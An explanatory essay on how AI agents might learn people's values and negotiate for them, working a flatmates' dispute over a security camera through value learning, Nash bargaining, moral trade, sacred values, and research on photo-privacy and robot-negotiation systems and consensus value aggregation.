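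Researchers have known about this difficulty since they first studied inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because many sets of weights can lead to the same behaviour, and explains that algorithms differ in the principle they use to pick one. The ambiguity is even greater when a program has to learn the rewards themselves and not just the weights. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem about rewards that depend on where a person is. For example, adding a bonus for entering a street and an equal penalty for leaving it would not change any driver's route. Fixing the scores in advance, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, removes much of this ambiguity but cannot separate values that always go together.

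An agent that only chooses routes for the driver on these roads can ignore the error. The error matters in a negotiation, where somebody may propose an option that improves one of the two values and worsens the other. Suppose the city's agent offers the driver a seat on a slow electric shuttle that scores four points higher for sustainability and one point lower for efficiency, with no change in comfort. The driver's agent would accept because the driver would gain 0.15 points by the learned weights, but the driver would refuse because the true weights give a loss of 0.67 points.

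Suppose Ruth has always bought simple household devices with no internet connection, which are both cheap and private. Her agent may have inferred that she is thrifty when she is protecting her privacy. Daniel's agent then offers to pay for a connected camera. The offer requires a choice between money and privacy, which Ruth's agent has never seen her make. Such offers are likely, because negotiators look for trades in which each side gives up what it values less.

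More varied observations can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that what a program learns from observing behaviour will carry over to new settings if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to results. Ruth's agent could also ask her a question that separates the two values, such as whether she would accept a connected device if it were free.

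### Learning the value systems of groups

One person's choices may be too few for an agent to learn from, but it could group people with similar value systems and learn from the group's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) argue that a single value system can misrepresent a diverse society, while a separate one for each member is hard to survey. Their program looks for a small number of value systems that represent people well and differ clearly from one another. It assigns each person to the value system that best predicts their choices, adjusts each system to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps.

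The researchers tested the method on real answers from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two connections nine times. The connections differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. They assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

The data show which connection each traveller preferred but not by how much, so the scores were harder to learn. In the researchers' example, three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on two values, and a person with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 prefers them in that order. If the last option scored (0.3, 0.7) instead, the order on each value would be the same, but no weights would put that option last, because its total would always lie between the other two totals or equal them. A program that first learns scores from the order alone may therefore learn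 scores that don't fit people's choices under any weights. A single value system matched 75.0% of the travellers' choices when the researchers learned the scores before the weights, and 80.7% when they learned both together.

With three groups the figure rose to 84.5%. About 262 travellers belonged to a group that cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 to one that put time first, and 38 to one that put cost first. The group that put time first had more than twice the average share of business travellers. The researchers chose three groups themselves, because the program always used as many groups as they allowed.

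A model that ignored values and was fitted only to the choices matched 96.4% of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values to explain fully. But people can read the value-based model, so a traveller could object that the agent has given comfort too much weight. The researchers had defined comfort themselves, as fewer changes combined with shorter intervals between trains. In the 28% of cases where one connection was better on only one of these, the definition didn't settle which was more comfortable, so the program learned its own ranking. When it learned a single value system for everyone, it gave comfort nearly all the weight, and the researchers suspect that it had ranked comfort in these cases to fit the choices. "Comfort" may therefore partly stand for other things that travellers liked.

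In 2026 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the approach to decisions that unfold over time, again with simulated people. Their program collects new comparisons as it learns, focusing on the kinds of behaviour it is currently evaluating. It matched 96.8% of preferences for 15 simulated firefighters and 90.8% for 28 simulated drivers, who balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort. An earlier version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons matched 91.5% and 77.1%.

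The drivers had 14 different value systems, but the program sorted them into only four to six groups, so some drivers received an agent with somebody else's weights, although these were usually close to their own. In some runs, two groups' value systems expressed different preferences but led to the same behaviour, much as on the Shanghai roads. The researchers say the program must ask fewer questions before anyone can use it in practice.

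### Choices that do not follow from values

All these methods can infer people's values only from choices that those values caused. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people decide by their values and that other factors, such as personal needs, matter only when two options tie. But people often choose for other reasons. Daniel may have left his phone's location sharing on because he never changes a setting, and Ruth may have bought a cheap camera because she couldn't afford a more private one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that if a model leaves out people's beliefs and constraints, their effects can end up in the rewards it learns.

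The Swiss data may contain an example. Travellers in the group that put cost first had incomes about 9% below the average, and 31% of them had access to a car, compared with 38% of all travellers. The researchers say this justifies the group's concern about cost, which is plausible. If so, the group's weight of 0.89 for cost may partly measure what its members could afford. An agent that treated this weight as a conviction might give up something its user cared about to save a small sum, and would keep doing so after the user got a better-paid job.

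Weights can also change with the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a driver might put efficiency first in general but sustainability first in densely populated areas. A single set of weights would average these priorities and fit neither situation. The researchers propose learning separate weights for different contexts, which would require even more observations of each person.

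### Surveys, reasons and interviews

Since behaviour can be misleading, an agent could ask people about their values directly, as psychologists have long done with questionnaires. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues note in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) that critics find these questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context. Ruth might rate privacy as very important on a questionnaire, but her agent could not infer from this what she thinks of a camera that films only the front door.

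Liscio and colleagues prefer to ask people why they made a choice. Somebody who installs solar panels may want to protect the climate, save money, or both, and the choice alone doesn't reveal which. The researchers compared several methods for ranking people's values, using a Dutch consultation on energy policy in which participants divided points among policy options and could explain their decisions in writing. When a participant's choices and explanations suggested different rankings, some methods gave priority to the explanations, based on the philosophical view that a person who values something will treat it as a reason when deciding.

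Rankings based on the explanations, with or without the choices, matched human evaluators' judgements better than rankings based on choices alone. This is good evidence that reasons contain information that choices lack. However, the evaluators were judging other people's values, so the result does not show that the participants would have agreed that the rankings described their own values. People may also leave out their less respectable reasons. Liscio and colleagues therefore suggest going back first to the participants whose choices and explanations conflict most. In their test, this improved the estimates no more than standard ways of deciding whom to ask.

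An interview gives an agent many more reasons to work with, and language models can now conduct interviews cheaply. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions about their lives and then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas between conflicting values or obligations, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their answers from the transcripts.

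The model predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly with information about the person and 39.2% without it. Choosing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. With only 46 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but an improvement of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. For 26 of the participants, the researchers also tried four fixed questions in place of the tailored follow-up questions, which made no clear difference.

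Su and colleagues had a second model examine 453 wrong predictions to find out what had gone wrong. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the participant's answer from the alternatives. Models stronger than GPT-5 now exist, but they could not find evidence that is missing from the transcripts. The transcripts did contain information about personality. With the follow-up questions included, the model's two guesses at a participant's Myers-Briggs personality type contained a correct one 54% of the time, compared with 33% without them. But even if Ruth told an interviewer that she is cautious and hates being watched, she might either accept or refuse a camera at the front door.

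Other studies report better results, but they test something different. Su and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers nearly as consistently as the people did when they answered again. Those questions were mostly about attitudes, which people readily describe in an interview. Su and colleagues also cite a comparison in which agents based on interviews predicted people's product ratings no better than agents based on fixed questionnaires, so questionnaires may be a reasonable substitute when the aim is to predict attitudes. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) takes this approach to retirement saving and builds each agent from about 175 of a person's survey answers.

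For decisions that involve conflicting values, Su and colleagues recommend short questions about what people have done in closely similar situations, rather than what they admire. The four fixed follow-up questions partly followed this approach but did not improve the predictions, so the new questions would have to be much more specific. Ruth's agent might ask whether she has ever stayed in a flat with a camera, where it pointed, and whether she covered it. Su and colleagues also advise against letting an agent built from a general interview make such choices without checking with the person first.

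## Bargaining between agents whose users weigh values differently

Once the two agents know roughly how their users judge the cameras, they can look for an option that each party prefers to its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail.

Suppose the landlord will decide for Ruth and Daniel if they can't agree. Both agents expect the landlord to pick something that scores 3 for privacy and 5 for safety. That outcome is worth 3.4 points to Ruth and 4.4 to Daniel, so any deal has to give each of them more than that.

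| Option | Ruth's gain over 3.4 | Daniel's gain over 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always recording | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| Recording only when the residents are out | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Front door only | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| No camera | 4.6 | −1.4 |

Two options would leave both flatmates better off than the landlord's choice. Ruth prefers the front-door camera and Daniel prefers the one that records when the residents are out, so their agents still have to bargain over which to choose.

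### Offers and concessions

Negotiating agents often use a protocol of alternating offers. One agent proposes an option, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. They continue until one of them accepts. If time runs out first, both parties get their fallbacks.

The protocol doesn't determine how much an agent should ask for. A common strategy is to set a target that falls as the deadline approaches, and to accept any option that reaches it:

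$$\text{target}(t) = f + (b - f)\left(1 - (t/T)^{k}\right)$$

Here *b* is the party's total for its favourite option, *f* is its fallback, *t* is the current round and *T* is the last one. The number *k* controls how quickly the agent concedes. With *k* = 1, the target falls by the same amount in every round. With a larger *k*, the agent hardly lowers its target until the deadline is close. Researchers call this a Boulware strategy, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive who used to make unions one offer and stick to it. An agent with a *k* below 1 concedes early and is called a conceder.

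Suppose there are ten rounds and the agents settle on the first option that reaches both targets. If both use *k* = 1, they settle in round 4, when Ruth's target is 6.16 and Daniel's is 5.96, on the camera that records when the residents are out. It is the only option that reaches both targets. If Ruth's agent uses *k* = 5 instead, no option reaches both targets until round 8, when Ruth's target is still 6.49 but Daniel's has dropped to 4.92. Only the front-door camera then reaches both. Because her agent held out longer, Ruth gets 0.4 points more than in the first case and Daniel gets 1.1 fewer.

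If both agents use *k* = 5, their targets don't overlap until round 9. Both would then accept either camera, so the result depends on which agent proposes first. They are also one round away from leaving the decision to the landlord, so a lost message could leave both worse off.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two bargainers know each other's preferences and both dislike delay, the more patient one gets the larger share. That is a reasonable prediction, but patience has little to do with whose moral concern is weightier. If Daniel is nervous about another burglary and Ruth can wait until spring, Ruth will probably get the better deal.

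### The Nash bargaining solution

A designer who doesn't want stubbornness to decide the outcome can have the agents apply a rule directly to the options. Efficiency is too weak a rule. It excludes the landlord's choice, because two cameras are better for both flatmates, but it can't settle which of the four options under discussion to pick. Ruth and Daniel rank these in opposite orders, so any change from one to another makes one of them worse off.

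The agents could settle this by choosing the option with the highest sum of totals, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered the sum a secondary criterion at most, because a self-interested agent won't generally accept less for itself just to raise it. The sum also treats one of Ruth's points as equal to one of Daniel's.

John Nash's solution of 1950 is to choose the option that maximises the product of the two gains over the fallback:

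$$(u_R - f_R)\times(u_D - f_D)$$

Here *u* is a party's total for the option, and R and D stand for Ruth and Daniel. The product is 2.8 × 2.3 = 6.44 for the camera that records when the residents are out and 3.2 × 1.2 = 3.84 for the front-door camera, so Nash's rule selects the first. Using a product favours balanced gains, because the result is close to zero when one side gains almost nothing, however much the other side gains.

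Nash didn't simply assume that multiplying was fair. He proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- No available deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- If the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- The choice stays the same if someone measures one party's satisfaction in different units or from a different zero.
- Removing options that the rule didn't choose makes no difference, as long as the fallback stays the same.

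The third condition is the most useful here because the agents never have to decide whether a point means as much to Ruth as to Daniel. If Daniel's agent multiplied all his totals by ten, his gains would be 23 and 12, the products would be 64.4 and 38.4, and the choice would be the same. But each person's own weights must still fit the scales for privacy and safety.

The fourth condition has attracted the most criticism because it prevents the outcome from depending on how much each side could have hoped to gain. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of its highest possible gain. With only two acceptable cameras, the fractions can't be equal, but the closest choice is again the camera that records when the residents are out. It gives Ruth 88% of her best acceptable gain and Daniel all of his, while the front-door camera gives her 100% and him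 52%.

Nash's theory also allows lotteries, which can give both people more than a fixed option would. Suppose the flatmates drew lots, with a three-in-four chance of the camera that records when they are out and a one-in-four chance of no camera. On average, Ruth would get 6.65 points and Daniel 5.78, slightly more than each gets from the front-door camera. No lottery in this example has a higher product than Nash's choice, so allowing lotteries doesn't change his solution. These totals don't show whether anyone would want to settle the matter by drawing lots.

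### How the fallback shapes the result

Both gains in Nash's product are measured from the fallback, so a different fallback can change the agreement even if nobody's values change. Suppose the landlord is now likely to choose a simple door viewer that scores 7 for privacy and 3 for safety. Ruth's fallback rises to 6.2 and Daniel's falls slightly to 4.2. Ruth no longer gains anything from a camera that records when the residents are out. The front-door camera gives Ruth a gain of 0.4 and Daniel a gain of 1.4, and becomes the Nash solution.

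Without the landlord, there is no camera unless Ruth and Daniel agree on one. Ruth's fallback is then 8 and Daniel's is 3. Every camera is better for Daniel and worse for Ruth than no camera, so her agent will correctly reject them all under the test of acceptance. If Daniel has already put up a camera that records all day, and it stays until they both agree to remove it, their positions are reversed. His fallback is 7, every change makes him worse off, and Ruth has to live with an arrangement she rates at 2.

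Daniel may have had no right to put that camera up. Nash's formula and its four conditions take the fallback as given, whether it came from a fair rule, a head start or a threat. An even division of the gains can therefore preserve an injustice that predates the talks. Somebody has to decide what happens if the flatmates can't agree, and that decision may matter more than the choice of bargaining rule. "No camera without consent" is the more attractive default in a shared home, but it too gives one person a veto.

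An agent can also lie about its fallback. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example of two cars at a junction, the lanes show where each car is heading but not how much getting there matters. Ruth's agent might get her the front-door camera by pretending that the landlord had promised her the door viewer. But if it exaggerated too much and claimed a fallback of 6.7, no option would appear to suit both sides. The landlord would then decide, and Ruth would end up with 3.4.

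### Exchanges across several issues

When the fallback is no camera, the agents can still reach a deal if they negotiate another issue at the same time. Suppose Daniel has a voice assistant in the living room that also sounds an alarm when it hears breaking glass. Removing it would add 3 points of privacy and take away 2 of safety, on the same scales as before. By their own weights, Ruth would gain 2 points and Daniel would lose 0.5.

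| Change | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Install the front-door camera | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Remove the voice assistant | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Both | +0.6 | +2.1 |

Ruth would refuse the first change by itself and Daniel would refuse the second, but the two changes together suit both flatmates. Each gives up something that matters less to them than what they gain. The package doesn't depend on their disagreement, though. It adds 3 points of safety and leaves privacy unchanged, so it would suit anyone who cares about safety at all.

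A bedroom swap is a better example of an exchange that depends on different weights. Suppose Ruth's room faces the street but has a strong window lock, and scores 4 for privacy and 9 for safety. Daniel's room is hidden at the back but has a weak lock, and scores 9 for privacy and 4 for safety. Ruth gives more weight to privacy and Daniel to safety, so if they swap, she gains 3 points and he gains 2. If their weights were identical, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. Such exchanges are a good reason to let agents negotiate about several things at once, although an agent that has learned the wrong weights may accept a bad exchange.

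The swap can also rescue the talks about the camera. With no camera as the fallback, Ruth's agent rejected every camera, but the agents can now negotiate about both matters together:

| Deal | Ruth's gain | Daniel's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap rooms, no camera | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.00 |
| Swap rooms, front-door camera | 1.6 | 4.6 | 7.36 |
| Swap rooms, recording only when the residents are out | 1.2 | 5.7 | 6.84 |

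Nash's rule now selects the front-door camera. Ruth would prefer the swap without the camera, but she still does better than she would if the talks failed.

### Moral trade

The same logic applies when people care about the world at large and not just their own home. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a great deal, and each thinks the world is better for it. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for trade that differences in moral views make possible.

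Such trades can work even between opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher the same amount to a gun control charity. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. They don't have to agree on how effective the two campaigns are. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, the two gifts together are worth the same to each of them as $500 for their own side. Sending $2,000 to Oxfam is then better for both if each thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

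People have tried this. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, and a federal appeals court later held that such swaps were lawful. A site meant to cancel out opposing political donations in 2012 closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, of two kinds. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet. She could check this, or Paul could put down a deposit that he forfeits if he cheats. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord considers much harder, since Paul may not know it himself. Software could help with the first problem, for example by letting Ruth's agent read the camera's log. I don't see how it would help much with the second.

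 A log only records what happened, and the second problem is about what would have happened without the deal.

An agent can exploit that gap by inventing moral concerns. Daniel's agent might claim that he strongly objects on moral grounds to leaving a home unguarded, just so that Ruth will pay him to set the objection aside. Her agent can't observe what he believes, and he may have made few past choices that would expose the lie.

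People can exploit the same weakness with threats. Ord mentions someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. In the flat, Daniel could announce a second camera for the kitchen that he doesn't want, and offer to drop it for a price. Ord accepts that such incentives could remove much of the value of moral trade, but doubts that they could make it worse than no trade, because people would stop making offers that had this effect. He is assuming that people would notice the pattern. An agent that compares each deal only with the current fallback will pay Daniel to drop the kitchen camera, and will pay again when he announces one for the bathroom.

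Ord also points out that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, someone should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer. An agent that maximises a weighted sum would also break such deals, unless its designers make a broken promise lower that sum.

Ord grants that a moral trade is only guaranteed to be better by the values of those who make it. He thinks the harm to others is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. This offers little reassurance to someone who doesn't take part, such as the neighbour across the hall.

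### Red lines and offers of money

Everything so far assumes that a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Psychologists use the term sacred values for commitments that people refuse to trade this way. Philip Tetlock and others studied them in the laboratory, mostly with American students and invented scenarios. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports that people in these studies reacted with outrage when asked to give up a sacred value for a material reward, though they might trade one sacred value for another. But participants changed their positions fairly easily, and some researchers concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred" and that people would give them up for a large enough reward.

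Ginges and colleagues therefore surveyed people with more at stake about hypothetical peace deals: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises in the deals. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, also said that no benefit to their people could justify the compromises. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students.

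Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal. In the basic version from one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. Another version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The added benefits reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, they increased both anger and support for violent resistance, whether the benefit was money or a promise of peace and prosperity.

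Symbolic concessions, in which the other side gave up or acknowledged something sacred, had the opposite effect. The odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students fell by about half, and the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers fell to a quarter. Participants didn't think these concessions made a deal more likely to succeed in practice, so they don't seem to have counted them as a hidden material benefit.

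The deals were hypothetical, and people who tell a researcher that a deal angers them might still accept it in a real treaty. But the pattern appeared in three populations on opposite sides of a conflict, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one group. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) repeats the warning that material incentives could backfire with devoted adversaries, but acknowledges that calculation also plays a part in struggles for power and resources.

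Another study from 2025, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, is more encouraging for negotiators. It used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible deals, and found 55 that both groups valued above the status quo. Many of the favourite deals combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement, with symbolic ones, such as recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. The two findings are compatible, because a population can favour a deal on the whole while a large minority rejects it whatever is offered in return. But Ruth's agent acts only for Ruth, so it has to know whether she would reject a deal in that way on this particular question.

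Suppose Ruth has a red line against recording in the living room. An agent that assumes money can offset any objection will treat each extra hundred pounds towards her rent as making the deal more attractive, when the money may make it more insulting. Giving privacy a higher weight can't correct this, because the agent would still count the extra money in the deal's favour. The agent has to discard any option that crosses her red line before it scores the rest.

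A weighted sum would also miss concessions that might help. Suppose Daniel apologised for putting up a camera without asking, and acknowledged that nobody should be filmed in their own home without their consent. This changes no score for privacy or safety, so a weighted sum values it at zero, and neither agent would offer it or ask for it. *Reframing Sacred Values* suggests several ways to overcome such barriers by changing how the parties frame a dispute. An agent could at least tell Daniel that an apology might help more than money. It probably shouldn't apologise for him, since an automatic apology would take him no effort and Ruth would know that.

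Red lines are also an advantage in bargaining, which gives people a reason to invent them. Suppose the landlord is the fallback and Ruth's agent declares that she will never accept less than 7 points of privacy. This rules out the camera that records when the residents are out and leaves the front-door camera as the only possible deal. Daniel's agent can't easily tell whether the limit is real. If it ignores the claim, it may cause real offence, but if it believes every such claim, it will often lose.

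### Agents that settle disputes over photographs

Researchers first worked out many of these ideas for group photographs on social networks. The person who uploads a picture usually decides who can see it, and the others can only ask for its removal afterwards. *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (2014) notes that one earlier system could detect such conflicts but left people to resolve them by hand. Jose Such, Francesca Mosca and colleagues later developed agents that look for a compromise.

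The best tested of these is ELVIRA, from the early 2020s. It represents an audience by two numbers, one for how many steps away in the network a viewer may be and one for how close each relationship must be. Every person in the picture has a preferred audience and ranks four broad values: openness to change, caution, making others happy and getting one's own way. An agent scores an audience by multiplying how well it matches the person's wishes by how far it promotes the person's values, with 4 points for the top value, 3 for the next, and so on. The uploader's agent adds up everyone's scores and recommends the audience with the highest total, with an explanation.

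This is closer to joint problem-solving than to bargaining. The designers assume that the agents cooperate and report honestly, and that people will accept the audience with the highest combined score even when it isn't the best for them. Adding scores across people also requires comparing one person's score with another's, which Nash's rule avoids.

The designers tested whether people would accept the recommendations. They recruited 470 participants and analysed the answers of the 335 who passed attention checks. Each participant imagined being one of the people in six photographs and judged the recommendations of one system. People were more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those of a system that considered only their wishes about the audience, or one that simply followed the uploader. The differences were small (effect sizes between 0.18 and 0.30). Overall, ELVIRA did no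 better on acceptance than a system that considered only values.

Participants were much more satisfied with its output, but the other systems gave little or no explanation, so this result mainly shows that people like to be given reasons. An earlier study with 64 participants found the same. It also suggested that people whose preference was not chosen wanted to know what was wrong with it, while those whose preference was chosen were happy to hear about its benefits. In both studies a computer generated the other people's preferences at random, so no participant had to reach an agreement with an actual friend.

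The agents also have to reveal something about their users to negotiate. If Ruth's agent explains that she doesn't want a photo to reach her employer, the explanation may be more sensitive than the photo. *PACCART* (2023) describes an agent that can hide its user's privacy requirements to varying degrees and still resolve conflicts.

### Robots that share a lift

More recent work gives ethical preferences to robots that compete for the same space. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that negotiation techniques have mostly dealt with economic preferences that share a common measure. They want machines to treat the law as fixed and negotiate the ethical choices it leaves open.

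*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for robots that push wheelchairs. Each user has graded how strongly they feel that certain people should go first, such as those who are elderly, injured or about to miss a flight. When two robots arrive at a lift with room for only one, they make alternating offers, and each new offer discloses one more fact about the sender's user. The receiving robot adds up its own user's grades for the facts it has heard, and gives way if the sum exceeds the sum for its own user's condition.

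In one example, an injured athlete gives 2 points to elderly people, 3 to injured people and 5 to people in a hurry to board. The other robot first discloses that its user is an elderly man. The athlete's robot compares the man's 2 points with the athlete's 3 and refuses to let him go first. When it later learns that the man's flight is about to leave, it adds 5 points to his total, compares 7 with 3 and lets him go first.

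Unlike an agent bargaining over gains, the athlete's robot gives way because the man's need is greater by her own standards. It would do so even if she had been first in the queue. The fallback, such as first come, first served, applies only when neither robot gives way, so an unfair fallback can't distort an agreement as it distorts Nash's solution.

Memon and colleagues invented ten users and tested all 45 pairs on two real robots, four times each in an airport scenario and a hospital scenario. The robots agreed in 77.8% of the airport runs and 73.3% of the hospital runs, and took 0.67 seconds on average. For 16 of the pairs, the outcome differed between the settings because users had graded the same needs differently in each. Every outcome matched what the researchers had worked out by hand from the same profiles, which shows that the program follows its rules. However, no real person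 judged whether the outcomes were acceptable.

The rules can produce odd results. The athlete also gives 2 points to people travelling with a pet, so an elderly man with a pet would score 4 and go ahead of her, although she thinks being injured matters more than being elderly or having a pet. Memon and colleagues deliberately treat moral preferences as soft constraints rather than vetoes, so users cannot set absolute limits. The system also rewards users who claim more conditions than they have.

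*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, June 2026) adapts the method for a single robot whose help two people want at once. The robot is guiding a woman with a small child to a bathroom when an elderly man asks the way to a pharmacy. It negotiates on behalf of both, making an offer based on one person's condition and evaluating it with the other's grades. The woman gives 2 points to the man's age and 7 to her child and her urgency. The man gives 5 points to people with a small child and 4 to the elderly, so the robot stays with the woman.

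The researchers again used ten fictional users, this time in a simulation. All 90 cases, covering each pair in both roles, matched the expected outcome. Each decision took between 1 and 1.6 seconds, of which about one second was start-up time. The robot can check some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but the researchers leave deliberate deception to future work. They present only a version for two people, and note that it isn't obvious what the robot should do if several newcomers agree with each other and the person it is serving disagrees.

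Neither user learns anything about the other's health, which is an improvement on two robots that disclose it fact by fact, but both have to trust one machine with everything. Unlike Ruth's assistant, which acts for Ruth, this machine is an arbiter between the two users. Since it holds both sets of grades, it could compare them directly without offers. Reichert and colleagues keep the offers because offers make it easier to explain a decision step by step.

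## Combining several people's values into a common set

Each of these deals settles a single question. Ruth's and Daniel's agents could instead compute a consensus value system for the household and reuse it, to avoid a new negotiation each for the doorbell, the spare key and the lodger.

### The value system closest to everyone's

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, choose the value system with the smallest total distance from those of the members. They measure the distance as

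$$U_p = \left[\sum_{i} s_i \sum_{j} |x_{ij} - c_j|^{p}\right]^{1/p}$$

Here *x* is the number that person *i* gives to item *j*, such as the weight of privacy, and *c* is the consensus number for that item. The factor *s* is the person's influence, which is usually the same for everybody. The program looks for the consensus numbers that minimize the result, once for people's interpretations of the values and once for their weights or rankings.

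The number *p* determines how much a long distance counts compared with several short ones. Suppose three people in another flat are choosing from the same four cameras, with the same scores. Leo gives privacy a weight of 0.2, Maya 0.3 and Nina 0.9, and each gives the remaining weight to safety.

| *p* | Consensus weight of privacy | Camera with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Always recording |
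| 2 | 0.47 | Recording only when the residents are out |
| 3 | 0.52 | Recording only when the residents are out |
| ∞ | 0.55 | Recording only when the residents are out |

With *p* = 1, the program adds up the plain distances, and the best consensus is the median, Maya's 0.3. Moving the consensus to 0.4 would bring it 0.1 closer to Nina but 0.1 further from both Leo and Maya. With *p* = 2, the program adds up squared distances, and the best consensus is the mean. With *p* = ∞, only the longest distance counts, so the consensus lies halfway between Leo and Nina, and Maya's opinion has no effect.

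Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, following earlier work on collective choice. But the formula measures distances between weights, which are a poor guide to how well people do. All-day recording, the choice at *p* = 1, is worth 8 points to Leo, 7 to Maya and 1 to Nina, or 16 in all. The camera that records when they are out is worth 6.8, 6.7 and 6.1, or 19.6 in all. When people share the same scores, a camera's total under the average weights equals the average of their own totals. Setting *p* = 2 gives those average weights, so it picks the camera with the highest sum, as most people would expect a utilitarian rule to do.

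The choice of principle hardly matters for Ruth and Daniel. With only two people of equal influence, every *p* above 1 gives a consensus weight of 0.55, halfway between theirs. At *p* = 1, every weight from Daniel's 0.3 to Ruth's 0.8 is equally good, so the formula doesn't give a single consensus.

### Energy policy and European values

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the Dutch consultation on six energy policies for the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Researchers had used the residents' answers to estimate 795 value systems, each with a ranking of five values. The table gives each value's position in the consensus ranking, where 1 is the top.

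| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At *p* = ∞ all five values tie, so the consensus gives the municipality no guidance. In a formal sense, this protects the residents with the most unusual rankings, because the largest gap between where any resident ranks a value and where the consensus ranks it falls from 3 places to 2, but the average gap grows by up to 8%.

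The results for interpretation were even less useful. The data recorded which values each resident considered relevant to which policies. The strongest link, made by 45.2% of residents, was between leadership and the policy under which the municipality takes charge. Because no link was made by half of the residents, the consensus at *p* = 1 was that no value is relevant to any policy. At *p* = ∞, every value was half relevant to every policy, because for each pair at least one resident saw a link and at least one did not. Only the mean preserved the differences in strength between the links.

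The other data came from the European Values Study, a large survey. Lera-Leri and colleagues treated each of 34 countries as a single member and compared two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's weight for religiosity was the share of its people who said religion was important in their lives.

| *p* | Religiosity, all countries equal | Religiosity, influence by population |
|---|---|---|
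| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When influence depends on population, permissiveness ranks first at *p* = 2 and religiosity ranks first at *p* = 3. Everyone's values are the same in both rows, so whoever sets *p* decides which value ranks first for Europe.

0.58 is halfway between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22. The countries in the study have about 687 million people, but at *p* = ∞ the other 32 countries have no effect on the result as long as they stay between these two. Here the method is egalitarian towards countries rather than people, and only towards the two most extreme countries. Lera-Leri and colleagues meant the example to illustrate the method, not to describe European values, but a government that used the method would face the same choice.

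They advise decision-makers to find the value of *p* at which the consensus is equally far from the two extremes, and to deliberately choose which side of that value to use. In their data this value lay between 2 and 3 and could differ between interpretations and weights, so the same *p* can favour the majority in one step and the outliers in the other.

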